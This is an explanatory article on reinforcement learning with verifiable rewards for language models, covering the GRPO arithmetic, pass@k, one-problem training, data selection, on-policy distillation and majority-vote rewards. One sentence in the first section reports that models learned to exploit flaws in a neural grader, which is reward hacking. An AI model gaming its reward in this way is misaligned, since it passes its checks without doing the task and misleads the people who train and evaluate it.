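# Reinforcement learning from very few examples or without labels, and what it implies for AI progress

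## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and what counts as a sample

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system makes attempts, gets a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Researchers long tested it mainly on games and simulated robots. It is now also a standard way to make large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, better at mathematics, programming and other work with checkable answers. Training usually uses thousands of problems, each with a known answer. In 2025, several groups reported that much less data can be enough. One trained a model on a single problem and roughly matched the result of training on 1,209. Others supplied problems without answers and rewarded the model for agreeing with itself. How surprising these results are depends on what the training uses.

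### From base model to reward

Developers first pretrain a language model by running a neural network over a vast quantity of text and adjusting its parameters (its internal numbers) until it predicts each next token well. A token is a word or a piece of one. The result is called a base model. At every position, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and software generates text by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. A base model will often continue a mathematics problem into a correct solution, since its training text included worked solutions. But it may also ramble or stop halfway, because it was trained to predict text rather than to solve the problem.

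Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, supplies that goal. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an unusually full public account in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero that the company trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. One training step went like this:

1. Software drew 32 questions from the training set.
2. The model wrote 16 complete attempts at each question. Each attempt is a rollout, and because the software samples tokens at random, the 16 differ.
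3. A program scored every rollout. For mathematics it compared the final answer with a reference answer, the label, and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code it ran a set of tests. A smaller matter, whether the model had put its reasoning between the right tags, earned a separate format reward.
4. An algorithm adjusted the parameters so that the better-scoring rollouts became more probable and the worse-scoring ones less so.

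DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem American high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The accuracy check covered only the end result, so the model could reach it in any way. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because a program cannot easily tell whether a proof is correct. It also did not use a second neural network to grade reasoning tasks, because it had seen models learn to exploit the flaws in such a grader.

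### The update, worked through

Step 4 is where the learning happens. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, reduces it to a product of two terms:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability the model assigns to output $a$ after the text $s$. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that output more likely. $\Psi$ is a score for how good the output was. The update makes the output more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

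The raw reward would be a crude choice for $\Psi$, since a correct answer to a trivial question would count as much as a rare success on a hard one. Most algorithms therefore use an advantage, a measure of how much better an attempt was than average. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used, takes the average from the other rollouts on the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

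Here $r_i$ is the reward for rollout $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all the rollouts on that problem.

If two of eight rollouts on one problem are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one rollout were correct, it would get +2.65 and each wrong one would get −0.38. If seven were correct, each would get +0.38 and the wrong one would get −2.65.

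Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all the rollouts receive the same reward. In the full book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert treats this as a bias, and some researchers drop the division. But dropping it also shrinks the updates from problems the model almost always fails, where an occasional success may be the most instructive result in the batch.

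If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains. All eight advantages are therefore zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the policy-gradient part of the update, however much computation the rollouts used.

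Groups are often unanimous, with every rollout correct or every rollout wrong. If the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, about 10% of groups of eight will be unanimous. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, about 92% will be. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, found that the share of problems with every rollout correct kept growing during training, so each batch carried less and less signal. The team therefore discarded unanimous groups and kept sampling until the batch was full of mixed ones. Their model's AIME score rose from 42 to 50 when they added this step, the last of several changes.

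The discarded rollouts still cost something. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the expected number of rollouts needed to see at least one success and one failure:

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

That is 3 rollouts at $p = 0.5$ and about 100 at $p = 0.01$ or $p = 0.99$. The paper is promoting a competing method, but the arithmetic is sound, and it shows how reported step counts can mislead. Runs that filter in this way usually report learning steps, and the number of sampling steps behind them can be several times larger. The DAPO team reports a better score than a comparable DeepSeek model in half the training steps, but those steps are updates, so the result does not establish that the run used half the rollouts. The team does argue that the filtering need not slow training much, because most of the waiting time comes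 from a few very long responses anyway.

The label appears only in step 3. The GRPO formula takes in eight numbers and would process the results of eight coin tosses the same way. Any rule that scores some rollouts in a group above others will produce an update, whether or not the scores reflect correctness. This makes training without labels possible, but it also means that a falling training loss or a rising reward is, by itself, little evidence that the model is giving more correct answers.

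### Measuring the result

Most of the scores in this literature are pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is right. Evaluators estimate it by sampling several answers to each question and averaging the results. DeepSeek drew 64 answers to each AIME question because it had found that always taking the most probable token led to repetitive text and to scores that varied widely between versions of the model.

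The companion measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If an evaluator has $n$ answers of which $c$ are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is one minus the chance of drawing $k$ failures without replacement. In the example with two correct rollouts out of eight, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is $1 - 15/70 \approx 0.79$. The more obvious shortcut, $1 - (1 - 0.25)^4$, gives 0.68. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that the shortcut is too low on average, which matters when two groups compare models using different numbers of samples.

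Two models can have the same pass@1 but very different pass@k. Suppose one model solves each of four problems a quarter of the time, while another always solves the first and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 25%, but as $k$ grows, the first model's pass@k approaches 100% and the second's stays at 25%. So if training raises pass@1 but doesn't change pass@k at large $k$, the model has probably become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

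A third way to use many samples is to take a vote. Scoring DeepSeek-R1-Zero on its most common answer raised its AIME result from 77.9% to 86.7%. Agreement among a model's rollouts evidently carries some information about correctness, at least if the model is already good, and majority-vote rewards rely on this.

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. At one position it is $H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ in the vocabulary. Researchers usually report the average over all the tokens in a set of responses. If only two tokens are possible, entropy is 0.69 when each has probability 0.5 and 0.06 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

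RLVR tends to reduce entropy, sometimes very fast. In the DAPO team's first runs, the responses in some groups became nearly identical, so those groups provided no training signal. Part of the cause was GRPO's clip, a safeguard that stops rewarding an update once it has raised a token's probability beyond a set multiple of its old value, commonly 1.2. Within that limit, a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Unlikely tokens therefore become more probable only slowly, even when they lead to correct answers. The team raised the multiple to 1.28, which kept entropy higher and added about two points on AIME.

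Entropy is safer to use as a gauge of how much a model is still exploring than as a predictor of its performance. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites an empirical rule from earlier work, $R = -a\,e^{H} + b$, in which the model trades variety for accuracy. Performance $R$ rises as entropy $H$ falls, reaching a maximum of $b - a$ when no entropy remains. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the relation between entropy and scores depends heavily on the task, and that entropy is a poor guide to performance on most benchmarks.

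### What counts as a sample

The term "sample efficiency" comes to this subject from research on game-playing agents, where a sample was a moment of play. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, note that the board-game program AlphaZero trained on 21 million games, which would take a professional playing five a day 11,500 years. The Atari 100k benchmark addressed this problem by limiting an agent to about two hours of play on each video game. Under that limit, Ye and colleagues' agent, EfficientZero, reached a median of 109% of human performance, with 500 times less data than DQN, a well-known earlier agent that had reached 96%. EfficientZero learned a model of the game that predicted what would happen next, then searched through imagined moves, so it used more computation but needed less play. Some of the earlier inefficiency also came from poor tuning.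 *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) showed that on games such as Pong an existing method could get the same results from 5 to 10% of the data people thought it needed. In all this work, interaction was scarce but labels were not, because the game kept score.

For a language model doing mathematics, the situation is nearly the opposite. Another attempt takes only processor time, but somebody has to supply the answer key. A claim that a method needs "few examples" or "no labels" can conflate five separate inputs.

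The first two inputs are distinct problems and labels. People count them as one because they usually come in pairs, but a problem can come without an answer, and labels take additional work. The DAPO team collected 17,000 problems from the web and competition sites, then had a language model rewrite questions so that each answer was an integer, because programs too often misread answers written as formulas. The third input is rollouts. The fourth is computation, which isn't proportional to the number of rollouts, since a rollout may be a few hundred tokens from a small model or tens of thousands from a very large one. The fifth is what the base model already knows from pretraining.

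The three runs below show how much these can differ. DeepSeek's is the conventional case. The other two are from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same small model on 1,209 problems in one run and on a single problem in the other.

| Training run | Distinct problems | Labels | Rollouts | Computation | Base model |
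|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 208,000 | one per problem | 5.3 million | 101,000 GPU-hours | 671 billion parameters, general |
| 1,209-problem run | 1,209 | 1,209 | 2 million | 8 GPUs | 1.5 billion parameters, specialised in mathematics |
| One-problem run | 1 | 1 | 2 million | 8 GPUs | 1.5 billion parameters, specialised in mathematics |

(The rollout totals are steps multiplied by rollouts per step, taking 2,000 steps for each of the small runs. The 208,000 follows from DeepSeek's statement that 10,400 steps of 32 questions amounted to 1.6 passes through the data; the company's itemised list for the later R1 model has only about 80,000 reasoning problems.)

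The second and third rows differ only in the number of problems and labels, which falls from 1,209 to one. Wang and colleagues filled each batch with 128 copies of the one problem and sampled eight rollouts per copy, so the model still produced 1,024 attempts at every step. DeepSeek used each label to score about 26 rollouts. Each label was used to score around 1,700 rollouts in the 1,209-problem run, and the single label in the one-problem run was used to score 2 million. The Atari researchers counted interaction, and by that measure the one-problem run is no more efficient than the 1,209-problem run. A majority-vote reward needs no labels, but it still needs problems and rollouts.

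The base-model column is the hardest to quantify and probably the most important. GRPO can only reinforce what the model already produces. If the model never reaches the right answer, every answer in a group gets the same reward, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability was already present in the base model and that training on one problem drew it out. If they are right, most of the examples behind their result were in the pretraining text, which sample counts leave out. Some of that text may even have included the test questions. DeepSeek removed about six million documents from its mathematical pretraining data because they overlapped with evaluation problems, but still warned that its filter could not catch paraphrases.

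## Experiments that train on one or a few examples

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on one problem. They took the problem from a pool of 1,209 that they had drawn at random from a public collection of about 40,000. Unlike DeepSeek, they gave no separate reward for format.

"Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example" tested its trained models on six mathematics benchmarks, including MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and two years of the AIME. Two problems worked especially well as training examples, one in geometry and one about wind pressure on a sail.

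| Training | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1,209 problems, rewarding any readable answer | 65.0% | 28.7% |
| Wind-pressure problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| Geometry problem | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| Both problems | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 problems | 73.6% | 35.9% |

The geometry problem alone equalled the full 1,209 on MATH500 and came within 0.2 points of them on the average.

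### How much of the gain is format

Most of the rise from 36.0% probably has little to do with mathematical skill. The scoring program looks for the final answer inside a typeset box, and the untrained model produced a box in only 60% of its MATH500 responses. About 40% of the responses also ended in repetition. To see how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues ran the training again with a reward of 1 for any answer the program could read, right or wrong. That run reached 65.0% (second row of the table).

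In the final version of the paper, for NeurIPS 2025, Wang and colleagues report that training on the geometry problem raised scores by 8.6 points on MATH500 and 7.0 on the six-benchmark average, beyond the gain from format correction. Format correction therefore accounts for about three quarters of the total gain on MATH500 and about 60% of it on the average. For the 1,209-problem run, the gains beyond format correction are 8.6 and 7.2 points. Training on one problem still does about as well as training on 1,209, but in both cases the gain beyond format correction is much smaller than the raw scores suggest.

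The untrained model was probably failing to finish its responses, and the format reward taught it to reach an answer and stop. Wang and colleagues had a larger language model judge whether each MATH500 response contained the right answer, boxed or not. The untrained model scored 35.8%, almost exactly its original score, so it had not been solving many more problems and leaving the answers unboxed.

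The baseline also depends on the numerical precision at which the model is saved. The training software saved models at a higher precision than the downloaded original, and the untrained model saved that way scored 39.6% on MATH500 and averaged 19.6% across benchmarks. These scores are arguably the fairer baseline, and using them reduces the average gain by another two points.

A worked example in the prompt can produce some of the same improvement without training. When the researchers put the wind-pressure problem and a model-written solution before each test question, the small model's average rose from 17.6% to 25.5%, and the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rose from 22.4% to 37.4%. Reinforcement learning on the same problem brought the larger model to 40.2%, so the prompt alone gave more than four fifths of that gain.

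### The wind-pressure problem

In the problem, the pressure $P$ of wind on a sail varies jointly as the sail's area $A$ and the cube of the wind's velocity $V$, so $P = kAV^3$. The pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds at 8 miles per hour, and the task is to find the velocity at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. The first case gives $k = 4/(2 \times 8^3) = 1/256$. The second then gives $V^3 = 32 \times 256/4 = 2048$, so $V \approx 12.70$ miles per hour.

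The training example's label is 12.8, which is slightly wrong. The base model could already do nearly all of the problem, but its answers rarely matched the label. Of 128 sampled answers, 57.8% were 12.7 or 12.70, and only 6.3% were 12.8. At that rate, about 41% of groups of eight would contain at least one rewarded rollout, which is enough for GRPO to learn from.

Wang and colleagues tried other labels. Correcting the label from 12.8 to 12.7 made little difference, with MATH500 scores of 74.8% and 73.4% respectively. (These scores run a little above those in the table because they use the best checkpoint for each benchmark separately.) Changing the label to 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave and could learn to repeat, cut the score to 57.0%. With an arbitrary number in the hundreds of thousands, which the model never produced, the score was 64.4%, about the same as with the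 format reward. Every rollout then earned 0, so every advantage was zero and only an entropy term remained. The training software includes this term by default to keep responses varied, and it raises this model's scores for a few steps even without any reward.

A wrong label thus seems to do more damage when the model can reach it. Large numbers of wrong labels also do damage. When the researchers corrupted 90% of the labels in the 1,209-problem set, leaving about 120 correct, the six-benchmark average fell to 31.2%, below the 35.0% from training on the wind-pressure problem alone.

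They also trained the model on just the step of the problem that was hardest for it, "Calculate $\sqrt[3]{2048}$". The average score was only 30.0%, 1.3 points above the score from training with the format reward. The original problem apparently worked better because it also included the steps leading to the cube root, most of which the model could already carry out.

### Gains after the problem is solved

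By step 100, the model was already giving the expected answer to its one training problem almost every time, but its test scores kept rising. The six-benchmark average gained another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the wind-pressure problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization. It did not appear in the 1,209-problem run, where test scores improved little after step 1,000 even though training accuracy had still not reached its ceiling after 2,000 steps.

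If every rollout were correct, the model would have nothing to learn from, but the entropy term keeps it trying variations, and some of them fail. At 99.9% accuracy, a step of 1,024 rollouts contains about one mistake, and GRPO gives especially heavy weight to a lone mistake in a group. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the solved problem then works as a check on exploration, because the reward penalises variations in reasoning that lead the model to a wrong answer. They don't prove this, but their ablations are consistent with it. Without the entropy term, scores barely improved after step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling rollouts more randomly added another 0.8.

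The other ablations show that the reward-driven update, the policy gradient, is the main cause of the improvement. Training with the policy gradient alone raised the MATH500 score to 71.8%. Training with only weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, and a penalty for drifting from the original model gave 39.0%, no better than leaving the model untrained. This distinguishes the result from "grokking", in which a network memorises its training data and generalises only much later, because grokking depends heavily on weight decay.

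Overfitting began after about 1,400 steps for the wind-pressure problem and 1,800 for the geometry problem. By step 1,860, the model's answers to the wind-pressure problem mixed the correct calculation with unrelated words in several languages. Yet its answers to test questions were still readable, and it scored 74% on MATH500. It had also begun to use words such as "recheck" and "recalculate" more often on the tests.

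At 1,024 rollouts per step, the model made about 1.4 million attempts at a single problem over 1,400 steps before it began to overfit. Wang and colleagues say that the method saves no computation and may need more than ordinary training does.

They also tested the model outside mathematics, on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice questions from school science exams. Training on the geometry problem raised the ARC-Easy score from 48.0% to 55.8% and the ARC-Challenge score from 30.2% to 33.4%. Training on the 1,209 problems lowered the scores to 42.2% and 29.9%. Most questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. A model that starts at 30.2% may simply have become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

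### Other problems and other models

Wang and colleagues trained the small model on 14 problems, one at a time. Six raised its MATH500 score above 70%. Four raised it to between 64.0% and 65.6%, about what the format reward alone would have achieved, and two raised it to around 67%. The other two did worse because the model almost never earned a reward. It scored 54.0% after training on one with a wrong label (4/5 instead of 2/3), and 45.0% after training on the other, a long probability question that was too hard for it. Almost any solvable problem seems to correct the model's answer format, but only six of the 14 clearly did more than that.

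The subject of the training problem poorly predicted which subjects would improve. A model trained on one number-theory problem scored 66.1% on the number-theory questions in MATH500, while one trained on a precalculus problem scored 82.3%.

The near-tie between training on one problem and training on 1,209 also doesn't hold for every model. The table below gives average scores on six benchmarks for other models that Wang and colleagues trained on the wind-pressure problem. The last column divides the one-problem gain by the 1,209-problem gain, and a dash means there is no six-benchmark average.

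| Model | Before | One problem | 16 problems | 1,209 problems | One problem's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | – | 35.9 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (general) | 2.0 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 22.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | – | 19.8 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 47.9 | 49.1 | 59% |
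| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | – | 38.2 | 58% |

Training on one problem came closest to matching the full set on the two base models that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. On the other models it gave between half and two thirds of the full set's gain, though for Meta's Llama model and the already-tuned "Instruct" version of Qwen, even the full set added only two or three points. Training on sixteen problems closed most of the gap wherever the researchers tried it. The DeepSeek model, which had learned from a larger model's worked solutions, began to get worse after about 100 steps on one problem but kept improving for longer on four or sixteen. These results suggest that a handful of problems is often enough at this scale, and that one is enough in favourable cases.

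### The labels behind the one label

Wang and colleagues found their problems by first training the model on all 1,209 for 500 steps. They recorded its accuracy on each problem in each pass through the data, then ranked the problems by how much that accuracy varied. The wind-pressure problem came first and the geometry problem thirteenth. The phrase "one training example" excludes this preliminary run, which used all 1,209 labels and about half a million rollouts.

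The ranking was hardly needed. Training on the problem ranked 1,201st gave 71.4% on MATH500, and training on the last-ranked problem gave 72.2%, so a random choice would have had a decent chance of working. The ranking may matter more for small sets. On the 7-billion-parameter model, training on the top 16 problems gave an average of 42.5%, compared with 40.2% for 16 random ones.

The choice of checkpoint is a more serious problem. The software saved a copy of the model every 20 steps, or 100 copies in a 2,000-step run, and Wang and colleagues reported the copy with the best average on the six benchmarks. Choosing it therefore required the answers to the benchmarks' 1,547 questions. Taking the best of 100 noisy scores also inflates the result somewhat. They treated every run this way, so the comparison between training on one problem and on 1,209 is less affected than the absolute scores.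 But somebody with only one labelled problem would have no way of knowing when to stop, and stopping late would have noticeably lowered the DeepSeek model's scores.

### Choosing a small training set

Two months before the one-problem result, Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, had made a more modest cut. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,523 competition problems, recorded the average reward on each problem in every pass, and gave each problem a score:

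$$s_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (r_i^k - r_{\text{avg}}^k)^2}{\sum_k (1 - r_{\text{avg}}^k)^2}$$

Here $r_i^k$ is the reward on problem $i$ in pass $k$, and $r_{\text{avg}}^k$ is the average over all problems. A problem that the model always solves has a reward of 1 in every pass, so it scores zero. A problem that it never solves also scores low once the average has risen. Problems score high when the model improves on them at about the same pace as it does overall. Keeping only the problems that scored above 0.6 left 1,389.

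A new training run on the 1,389 selected problems gave 78.0% on MATH500, compared with 76.6% for the full set and 66.0% for 1,389 problems chosen at random. The lead over the full set is seven questions out of 500 and could easily be chance. The 12-point lead over the random set is the main evidence for selection, but later results cast doubt on it. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model on sixteen random problems and reached 76.0%, although their training setup was different.

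In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison by training on the 1,389 selected problems and on random sets of the same size from the same pool, three times each. (They describe the pool as olympiad problems, while Li and colleagues say it came from the harder levels of the MATH dataset, but the size is the same.) The selected set scored 70.9% on MATH500 and the random sets 69.7%. On a benchmark of olympiad problems the scores were 38.0% and 38.1%, and on grade-school arithmetic the random sets scored 1.4 points higher. Most of the original advantage may therefore have come from an unusually weak random baseline. The scoring method also requires a full training run with all 8,523 labels before it can discard any.

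To rank training problems without labels, Chen and colleagues used attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information between positions in the text. They switched off each of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-Math-7B in turn, measured how much worse the model became at predicting 50 olympiad-style problems and 50 trivial sums, and kept the 46 heads that mattered most for the harder set in particular. Then they ran each of 17,186 training problems through the model once, recorded how strongly those 46 heads responded, and corrected for the length of the problem.

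Across 58 training runs, the researchers found no evidence that the problems engaging these heads most make the best training data. Training on the tenth of the problems that engaged the heads least beat training on a random tenth by 2.0 points on grade-school arithmetic, 2.9 on undergraduate science and 1.6 on olympiad problems, but trailed it by 0.6 points on MATH500 and 1.6 on AIME. On the 8,523-problem pool, the ranking made no detectable difference, and on a smaller model, the direction of the ranking that was useful changed.

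These effects are close to the noise. One comparison run used all 17,186 problems, but its 1,000 steps reached only about 1,000 of them (5.8%). A run on a random tenth of the problems also got through about 1,000. The two conditions were practically the same experiment, yet their average scores differed by 2.1 points on undergraduate science and 1.2 on MATH500. Training on the problems that most engaged a random set of 46 heads also did nearly as well on grade-school arithmetic as the best of the deliberate selections. The scores were averaged over five training runs per condition, and other claims about data selection would be easier to judge if more researchers did the same.

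Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI-Math*, returned to single problems but changed which problem they used as the model changed. They used Qwen3-VL, a newer family of models that can also read images, and began with 243 problems. The model attempted each problem 16 times, then tried to combine pairs of its own attempts into better solutions. When one attempt was right and the other wrong, 272 of 621 combinations were correct. One attempt in each of these pairs already contained the answer, so this result is weaker evidence of hidden ability than it may seem.

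For the 8-billion-parameter model, this search left 28 candidate problems. The researchers trained on the candidate with the highest value of

$$S = p(1-p) \times D \times \text{(share of readable answers)}$$

where $p$ is the model's success rate and $D$ measures how widely its answers disagree. The first factor is largest when the model succeeds half the time. After as many as 700 steps they scored the candidates again with the updated model, picked another problem, and repeated the process for a third. The three stages came to 33,600 rollouts, about a sixtieth of what Wang and colleagues spent on one problem.

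The average over four benchmarks rose only from 53.23% to 55.02%, and nearly half of that gain came from answering one more AIME question out of 30. Training on just the first selected problem gave 54.16%, while training on a random candidate gave 53.31%, hardly more than no training. Joint training on all 28 candidates with the same number of rollouts gave 54.08%. On the 4-billion-parameter model, joint training scored 54.80%, higher than the three-problem sequence at 54.23%. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they chose checkpoints using 192 questions that belong to two of the test sets.

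These gains were smaller than the jump from 17.6% to 35.7%. The models had already been through instruction tuning, like the Qwen "Instruct" model that gained only 1.5 points from the wind-pressure problem, so little sloppiness remained to correct. The much smaller number of rollouts may also have limited the gains.

Training on problems in sequence caused some forgetting too. The 8-billion-parameter model solved its first problem in all 16 attempts after the first stage, but in only 8 of 16 after the second. When the researchers later retrained it on that first problem, it went from solving four variants of the other two problems in 64 of 64 attempts to 23 of 64. The 4-billion-parameter model got worse at the problem it was being trained on, going from 5 correct attempts out of 16 to 1.

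### One prompt and a teacher

A reward of 0 or 1 for a whole solution is a thin signal. In on-policy distillation, the model still writes its own rollouts, but a stronger model, the teacher, grades every token. If the student has written token $y_i$ after the text $s$, that token's advantage is

$$A_i = \log \pi_T(y_i \mid s) - \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid s)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's probability and $\pi_\theta$ the student's. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher favours it more than the student does. It needs no label, and it does not matter whether the solution ends up correct.

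Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, tried on-policy distillation with one problem. The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the teacher was a model of the same size and family that had already been improved by reinforcement learning. Each step used 64 rollouts. After 300 steps, the student's average on three mathematics benchmarks had risen from 59.1% to 68.5%, close to the 69.8% reached by a run on about 17,000 problems. By step 1,000, the one-problem run was still at 68.4%, while the full run had climbed to 72.1%.

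Fu and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the useful unit of training data is the partial solution, because the teacher supplies a target at every point in every rollout. They sorted the points that the full run visited into 200 clusters according to the teacher's internal representation, then counted how many of those clusters other runs reached. Training on one problem reached 71.5% of them, while training on 16 problems chosen to be dissimilar reached 98.9%. The student trained on those 16 matched the full run over 300 steps. The percentages depend on the number of clusters (with 500, one problem reaches 56.4%), but the order stays the same. In a separate test, they fixed the problem and the number of updates and varied only how many different rollouts the student learned from. Accuracy rose steadily from 1 rollout to 64, which supports the idea that variety produced the gains.

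The student learned at about the same speed whether it trained on 1, 4, 16 or 17,000 problems. In each case, its distance from the teacher fell by 78% to 84% between steps 30 and 300.

*What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), by a second group, reports a similar result with the same student and teacher. The best single problem gave an average of 51.7%, against 53.7% for the full set. The paper also reports that hard problems consistently beat easy ones, whereas Fu and colleagues found that an easy, a medium and a hard problem worked about equally well, even though the student never solved the hard one. Fu and colleagues tested just one problem at each level, so they could easily have missed an effect of difficulty.

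Another experiment compared one-shot RLVR with distillation on the same medium-difficulty problem. After 1,000 steps, distillation had improved the test score more than twice as much as RLVR, and it stayed ahead when both methods generated the same number of tokens. The answers in each RLVR group soon became nearly unanimous, which gave GRPO little training signal, while the teacher's probabilities still differed from the student's on problems the student had mastered.

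When Fu and colleagues replaced the problem with an empty prompt, followed only by the marker that starts the model's reasoning, the student still finished with a score within about a point of the run on real problems. So did a student trained on ordinary chatbot conversations, about 0.17% of which concerned mathematics. The information came from the teacher, which someone had already paid to train. Distillation also trains the student to behave like the teacher, whereas RLVR can reward a solution that no existing model would have written.

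## Experiments that reward a model for agreeing with itself

On-policy distillation needs no labels because a stronger model supplies the training signal. Other methods need neither labels nor a stronger model. The model attempts each problem several times and is rewarded for answers it gives often or confidently. Researchers call this an intrinsic reward. The assumption is that these answers are more likely to be right than the model's other answers.

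### Votes and confidence

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced an early version that several later methods reuse, the majority-vote reward. If a model's rollouts on a problem end in the answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$, and $\hat a$ is the most common of them, then

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rest of the training is ordinary RLVR, with the vote in place of the label. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts for each vote and used 32 of them in the update.

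A vote needs short final answers that a program can compare, but confidence rewards need only the probabilities that the model gave its tokens. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested four confidence rewards. In the table, $T$ is the length of the response, $\pi_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token at position $t$, and $y_t$ is the token it wrote there.

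| Reward | Formula | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(U \parallel \pi_t)$ | distributions far from $U$, which treats all tokens as equally likely |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | low entropy at each position |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \pi_t(y_t)$ | tokens that were probable, on average |
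| Probability | $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$ | a response that was probable as a whole |

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. Comparisons repeatedly include Intuitor, which uses self-certainty, and RENT, which uses token-level entropy.

### Training on the test questions

Zuo and colleagues trained the model on the questions of one benchmark, without the answers, and then scored it on the same questions. This is reasonable for someone who has a fixed batch of questions to answer, but the scores are not comparable with ordinary benchmark results. The last column averages four benchmarks: the two shown, a set of AMC competition problems, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

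| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 23.5 → 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 31.1 → 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 32.4 → 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 26.8 → 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 53.8 → 64.5 |

The first row is the small model from the one-problem experiments. On MATH-500, training it on the 500 unlabelled test questions worked about as well as training it on the single labelled geometry problem, and much of the gain probably comes from format again. Zuo and colleagues found further evidence of this when they split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained the small model on each level separately. Before training, it scored 25.9% on the easiest questions, worse than its 36.3% on the middle level, and its responses to the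 easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, those responses averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% of them were right. The model probably hadn't learned when to stop before this training. On the hardest level, its score rose from 22.3% to 39.2%.

Format is a less convincing explanation for the gains in models that had already been through extensive post-training. Qwen3-8B gained almost 20 points on AIME, and a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 51.7% to 69.2%. On GPQA, the five models' scores changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 points.

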